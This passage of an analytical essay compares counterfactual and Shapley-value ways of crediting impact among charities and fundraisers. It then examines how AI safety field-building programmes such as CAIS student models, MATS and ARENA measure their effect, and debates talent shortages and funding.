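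The post also answers Sempere's example of the twenty people. Each should ask what the other nineteen would do if one person left. If the others would switch to their own projects, leaving raises the total from 100 to 200. If they would carry on with a doomed project, leaving lowers it from 100 to 10. Counterfactual reasoning leads to the right choice either way, as long as people can predict each other. Manheim replied to a similar argument that telling people to model counterfactuals better amounts to telling them to "get the correct answer". That objection is fair, but the Shapley value doesn't predict what the others will do either.

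Another objection is that it can reward redundant work. Halstead imagines 100 organisations campaigning for a policy that needs only 50 of them. Funding any one of them would change nothing, yet each would get a hundredth of the credit. Sempere accepts equal shares for five people who all step onto a platform that needs four, but gives no credit to a fifth person who joins only after seeing the other four there.

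The discussion of Manheim's post includes a numerical example in which three teams can each try to develop the same thing, such as a vaccine. Success is worth 8, each attempt costs 2, and each has an independent 50% chance of working.

| Teams that try | Chance of at least one success | Expected benefit | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

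With three teams, each one's Shapley share is a third of the net value, or about 0.33. Because this is positive, all three go ahead, although one or two would have been better. Vasco Grilo, who defends the Shapley value, replied that a positive share only means that trying beats doing nothing, and that teams should compare their share per unit spent with their other options. This doesn't fix the problem, because each team's share of the benefit is about 1.17 per unit spent, while the third team adds only 0.5. Manheim eventually conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited the post, though he still thought that funders too often ignore how others will respond to them.

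The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. In Savoie's example, if the gift needed all four organisations, each one's share is a loss of $250, or $300 if the donor also counts as a contributor. Sempere gives a more extreme case, in which an Indian state vaccinates three million people and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. The charity's share costs $0.40 per vaccination if the government counts as one contributor, but $2.20 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, even though the reminders worked equally well. An organisation could even increase its total share by splitting in two.

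Côté and Steuwer think the Shapley value is in principle the right measure when benefits come in lumps, but that evaluators seldom have the information to calculate it. They discuss campaigns against practices such as female genital mutilation, which may achieve little until enough families abandon the practice and then succeed all at once. To calculate the shares, an evaluator would have to know what each possible group of contributors would have achieved, and nobody knows in advance where the tipping point lies. Recruitment into effective altruism has a similar problem, because ten organisations can form 1,024 different groups, counting the empty one, and a donor survey can't show how much people would have given under each. A counterfactual estimate is also difficult, but it requires only one hypothetical case per organisation, in which that organisation is absent.

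A reader of the 2026 blog post and one of Manheim's critics therefore want to use counterfactuals to make decisions and Shapley values to assign credit. This works for most of the examples above. A donor deciding whether to fund outreach should look at the $4 or the −$2, depending on which choice is open, and the −$1 is useful mainly for describing afterwards how the two organisations did. But credit affects later decisions, because donors reward organisations that report good results. Halstead would rather avoid credit altogether. When Founders Pledge asked campaigners how much credit they deserved for a policy change, they gave answers like 40%, which Halstead couldn't interpret. Asking when the change would have happened without them worked better.

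### What organisations do about it

In the 2018 discussion, a commenter from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, said that it rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. It usually assumed that the person would otherwise have made the same change six months to four years later. It also sometimes counted costs that fell on other groups.

Fundraisers use similar percentages. Whitfield's (2025) *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* lists the shares of donations that evaluations have credited to an organisation's influence. The lowest is 26%, for people who gave through Giving What We Can without a pledge, and the highest is 50%, CEARCH's estimate for Giving What We Can's pledgers. Effektiv Spenden, a German fundraiser, used 32%.

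If each of Savoie's four organisations claimed 30% of the $1,000 gift, it would count $300 against the $500 it spent and correctly report a loss. Together, however, they would still claim $1,200. The percentages are also averages, so 30% could mean that three donors in ten gave only because of the organisation. If those three would not have given without a second organisation either, both would count their gifts in full. Whitfield suggests asking donors at checkout who else deserves credit for their gift. This would at least show where claims overlap, but the toolkit has no step for dividing the credit among those they name.

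Giving What We Can openly counts such gifts in full. If a donor would have given nothing without both Giving What We Can and GiveWell, Whitfield's evaluation credits Giving What We Can with the whole amount. The reasoning is that GiveWell exists anyway, so Giving What We Can's incentive to work with that donor should reflect the full value of the gift. This is the same as treating the research as certain in the $6 example. It makes sense for a donor choosing whether to support Giving What We Can, but it would mislead anyone who added the result to GiveWell's own figures.

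Giving What We Can does divide the value of a pledge between recruiting the pledger and keeping them giving. Of the $15,000 it attributes to an average pledge, it recommends crediting $10,000 to recruitment and $5,000 to its own later work. Otherwise, a partner organisation that recruits pledgers could claim the full $15,000 without counting the cost of that later work. Whitfield calls the split subjective and chose it partly for the incentives it creates. The split would match the Shapley value if a pledge with no follow-up were still worth $5,000.

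Savoie had asked for open methods, more consistency between organisations and independent evaluation. Rethink Priorities' *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving* (2026) describes a study that partly meets this request by putting estimates from 22 fundraising organisations on a common basis. Among organisations with roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the difference in counterfactual estimates came from their methods rather than their donors. A common method makes the figures easier to compare, but to add them correctly, someone would still have to match donors across organisations and count each gift once.

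## Does the argument work for AI safety talent?

Field-building in AI safety means running courses, fellowships and student groups. These programmes mostly bring in people, and one person's year of work can be worth far more than another's. This makes their results harder to measure than a fundraiser's, which come in dollars.

### The path from a course to research

To do useful research, a student who takes an AI safety course still has to pursue the field seriously, get into a doctoral programme or qualify without one, find a research post, choose a topic that matters, and stay. If half the participants get past each of these five steps, about 3 in 100 reach the end. If 70% get past each one, about 17 in 100 do, so a moderate error repeated at every step produces a fivefold error in the result.

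Success rates also don't carry over from one programme to another. A secondary-school pupil still has every step towards an AI safety career to complete, while a doctoral student has fewer left but may have been heading into the field anyway. So each programme's evaluation needs to estimate how likely participants are to complete each step, and how likely they would have been to complete it without the programme.

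The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does both research and field-building, commissioned an early attempt at these estimates. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). The formula for one participant is:

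QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × q(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years

- s is the value of the person's role, where a scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1
- a is ability, relative to the average machine learning researcher
- h is the amount of research the person does at time t
- r is the relevance of the topic
- p is productivity relative to the person's career peak
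- d is a discount for later research, 20% a year by default
- q is the chance that the person still works in AI

The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it. In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist. The programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60, instead of on topics with no relevance to safety. Ignoring discounts, each student produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs on average, so the programme produces 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

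The results below include all the adjustments. CAIS also modelled three events for professionals at a machine learning conference and two hypothetical grants that pay researchers directly.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Grant: one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
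| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Grant: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

On these figures, the stipends do twice as well as paying a scientist, and the student group does almost as well. All three professional events do better still, mainly because they cost little per person.

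The stipend estimate also shows how much each adjustment can change a result. It started at 560 QARYs per $1 million, rose to 2,600 once the model included job prospects and the value of each role, and reached 18,000 once it included ability and relevance. Accounting for productivity, people leaving the field and the discount then reduced it to 340. The discount rate is 20% a year, so research done eight years from now counts 17% as much as research done today.

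### What readers doubted

One reader asked how a single year of funding could produce 84 years of research. The reply was that the imaginary scientist has ten times average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100, which small discounts reduce to 84. The students in the other programmes have roughly average ability, so the comparison favours the scientist. If the scientist also had average ability, the grant would produce about 17 QARYs per $1 million, and the student group would be eight times as good as the grant instead of slightly worse. Another reader found that every ability setting in the code was equal to one, and asked where the ten came from.

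A reader raised similar doubts about the conference social, calculating that it was supposed to produce about half a QARY per attendee by making each person's research roughly 25% more relevant, which seemed a lot for one event. The modellers also warned that socials scale badly, so a funder could not spend $1 million on them with the same cost-effectiveness.

Most of the inputs came from practitioners "following a short moment of thought", and CAIS staff then adjusted them. The relevance weights affect the results most, and the modellers acknowledged that two plausible sets of weights could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. Readers wanted to know which numbers came from evidence and which from CAIS's own opinions. The models are most useful for identifying what people disagree about, and are a poor basis for choosing between estimates as close as 140 and 170.

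QARYs also measure only research, so a Senate adviser who writes a good law would add none. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowship in 2025, and it lists the US Senate among the places its alumni went.

### A rougher calculation

An evaluator of AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, made a simpler estimate. If producing one new researcher costs $30,000, and each does ten quality-adjusted years of research, $1 million buys 333 such years. This assumes that none of them would have become researchers otherwise. If half would have, the figure falls to 167. If they also work five years instead of ten, it falls to 83.

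A reply on the EA Forum pointed out that at a 20% annual discount, even an endless career is worth only five years of present research. The evaluator then counted ten years of work as 4.5, assumed that half the entrants become scientists, ignored the engineers, and lowered the estimate to about 75. A three-year delay before entrants start work would halve this to about 38. If half the entrants would have joined the field anyway, it falls to 19, the same as the figure for a summer course that CAIS has discontinued. Each of these corrections is reasonable, and together they reduce the original figure by about 94%.

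### Where trainees go

Field-builders now have better data on what participants go on to do. MATS, a 12-week fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, has had 446 fellows in four years. It reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

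Christopher Clay also got roughly 80% in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, using the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. Clay warned that the figure was rough. It relied partly on AI tools and partly on a quick judgement of what counts as AI safety, and the dataset covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, some of whom were still taking part. About 11% went on to another fellowship, which Clay thought inefficient. A commenter replied that some people need six months to change careers and others need three.

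The evidence is thinner for introductory courses. *Field Building Analysis*, an online reference page, reports that 37% of people who took courses from the training organisation BlueDot in 2022 work full-time in AI safety. That figure is second-hand, and the cohort predates most of the field's recent growth.

None of these percentages shows how many people would have entered the field anyway. For example, six participants in the eighth course run by ARENA, a five-week technical program, had offers of full-time safety jobs when it ended in 2026, but all six had those offers before it began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were at ARENA. Most of the eight people with offers at the end of ARENA's fifth course had also arrived with them. The program didn't recruit the people who arrived with offers, though it may have made them better at those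 jobs, which is why many of them came.

A high retention rate can mean that a fellowship changed few careers. If it admits only people already committed to AI safety, most will stay in the field, but most would have worked in it anyway. A fellowship that also admits people who are unsure will lose more of them, but those who stay are more likely to have stayed because of the fellowship.

Some of the benefits that alumni report may also add little to the field. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 people said the fellowship had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Alumni chose whether to answer, so the survey probably overstates the programme's benefits. Better skills add to the field, but a stronger CV may only help one good applicant beat another. If the rejected applicant would have been 90% as good, the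 programme has added the equivalent of a tenth of a researcher, unless that applicant finds equally useful work elsewhere.

### More trainees than posts

How often that happens depends on whether hiring keeps up with training. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. Technical staff doubled to 600, and staff in policy, advocacy and similar work rose from 100 to 500. Commenters objected that the count misses people who do safety research at organisations not labelled as AI safety organisations, many of them in universities or in China. The count also includes some people who work on other subjects. A researcher at one Cambridge centre, listed with 25 workers, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

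In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. If 80% of them stayed, the field would gain at least 1,600 workers in a year, more than the 1,100 counted in the whole field in 2025. The field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate it would add only about 440 workers in 2026. It may be much larger than the 2025 count, or growing much faster than before. Some fellows already have jobs, and some will do a doctorate or another fellowship. But the 80% figure comes mostly from older and more selective programmes, and it seems unlikely to hold for all of the 2026 fellows.

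The supply of mentors is an even tighter limit. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations were short of senior people to supervise juniors. Even those with money hired only people who needed little supervision. Teichman also heard that AI tools help experienced engineers more than beginners, who tend to accept bad code. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. A career model that assumes today's undergraduates will do decades of research after graduation therefore looks optimistic.

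The shortages are therefore in particular roles. Zurek thinks new training programmes could still do a lot of good if they recruit senior people or fill gaps such as research management, operations and security. A good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Yet experienced people find it hard to enter the field. In the discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one reader reported hearing "too rigid and rule-bound" from several people in conversations about moving into the field. Selection is also harsh for junior applicants, with many fellowships accepting fewer than 3% and some leaving places empty.

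Average and marginal returns can differ for talent, as they do for money. The first fellowships supplied researchers to organisations that could supervise them, but the next one may add less because its applicants may outnumber the people those organisations are able to supervise.

### The Transformative AI Fund

In 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund closed after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place, with a full-time head and about $1 million to start. Under its principles-first plan, the Infrastructure Fund had left field-building for AI safety to specialist funders like these. The new fund can also fund field-building, but it mainly argues that the field has plenty of programmes for finding and training people and too few organisations to employ them.

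The argument starts from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, cited by EA Funds, that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned philanthropic spending. Much of the early money would fund efforts to make the arrival of advanced AI go well. Donors can spend it only if there are organisations to hire people and run projects, and those take time to build. A potential founder has to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. Many large funders don't make grants that small. The fund will usually give less than $150,000 at a time, and expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal.

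If this is right, a small grant has a multiplier effect in two ways, by creating jobs for people whom others have already trained and by giving later donors something to fund. The forecast of more money is plausible, since Anthropic, a leading AI company, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. We can still only guess how much of that wealth will reach AI safety charities.

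The evidence for the claim about organisations is weaker. Zurek suspected that the field could use more founders but found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage. Several incubators already help people start AI safety organisations. New organisations also need senior researchers, and hiring them from existing organisations doesn't increase the number of people who can mentor juniors. A new organisation helps most when it brings in experienced people from outside the field or lets a capable researcher lead a team.

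### Long chains of impact

Years before most of these fellowships existed, Peter Hurford warned that effective altruism could fall into a "meta trap". Meta organisations are often several steps away from any direct good, and if one step fails, the rest achieve nothing. Hurford also feared that these organisations might become good at expanding the movement without getting direct work done. Hurford thought some of the best recruitment came from doing direct work well. GiveWell attracted many people to effective altruism through its research, with little outreach.

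Rohin Shah extended the warning with an example from CEA. A team there supported local groups, the groups persuaded people to take Giving What We Can's pledge, pledgers gave to charities, and the charities distributed bednets. Each link had a number to aim for, and each could raise its number without doing more good:

- the CEA team could count large groups, so groups might hold big speaker events and call vaguely interested students members
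- groups could count pledges, so they might use free food and social pressure to get signatures from people who soon drop out
- Giving What We Can could count money already donated, so it might look after people with salaries and neglect students, who then forget their pledges
- a bednet charity could count the cost per net, so it might work where distribution is cheap instead of where malaria is worst

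Shah didn't believe all this was happening, but found weaker versions plausible, particularly for pledges from local groups. Honest optimism can compound along a chain of organisations in the same way. If five organisations in a row each overestimate their effect by 20%, the first will overestimate the final result by about 150%.

Shah replied to Hurford that a meta organisation usually supports many groups, and it is very unlikely that all of them achieve nothing. The main risk is therefore that the meta organisation doesn't help them enough to justify its cost. But supporting many groups doesn't protect against errors they all share, such as counting signatures in the same misleading way.

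AI safety has a similar chain, from student groups to courses, fellowships, jobs and research. Participants, places filled and retention are easier to count than useful research, and a fellowship can improve its retention by choosing people who already have job offers. Hurford wanted projects further from direct work to get more scrutiny. Shah suggested publishing individual cases, as 80,000 Hours did with career changes, so that readers can see what the totals include. For fellowships, a stronger test would compare the later work of people who narrowly got in with that of people who narrowly missed out, and programmes that reject most applicants have many people in both groups.

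### Does the money mainly sustain a community?

Jacob Davis makes a harsher charge in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Davis accepts that bednets are a good use of money but argues that most of the money now supports an "insular subculture" around the tech industry. By Davis's count, Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health. Davis doubts that AI safety deserves this share by the movement's own standards, arguing that nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI, that the field is no longer short of money, and that safety research often makes AI systems more capable. In Davis's account, the funding does provide conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people already in the subculture.

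This is an opinion about the movement as a whole, not evidence of what the Infrastructure Fund's grants achieve. The spending figures show which causes received money but not whether the work was useful, because a grants database records a salary the same way whether it funded valuable research or went to a friend. The figures also cover only one year. Coefficient Giving has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's grants for 2026, more than all the 2025 grants in Davis's count, though it calls this a one-off surge. Anthropic's market value isn't a budget for safety research, and a field can make progress without a complete plan.

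The point about capabilities is more serious for field-builders. CAIS's models give irrelevant research a weight of zero, but research that speeds up dangerous AI should have a negative weight. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. That share is small, but its effect depends on what those fellows do, and safety teams can contribute to capabilities too.

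Field-builders would answer that the community has produced people who do the work. Alejandro Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, calls it "remarkably successful at recruiting and deploying talent", and traces that success to ideas from before 2016 and skills built up over the following five years. On that timescale, job counts taken a few months after a fellowship would miss much of the benefit. In Clay's data, only 12% of fellows had done another fellowship before, which suggests that the programmes aren't simply recruiting the same people. The true share is probably higher, because people are less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn. A first-time fellow may also have spent years in a student group.
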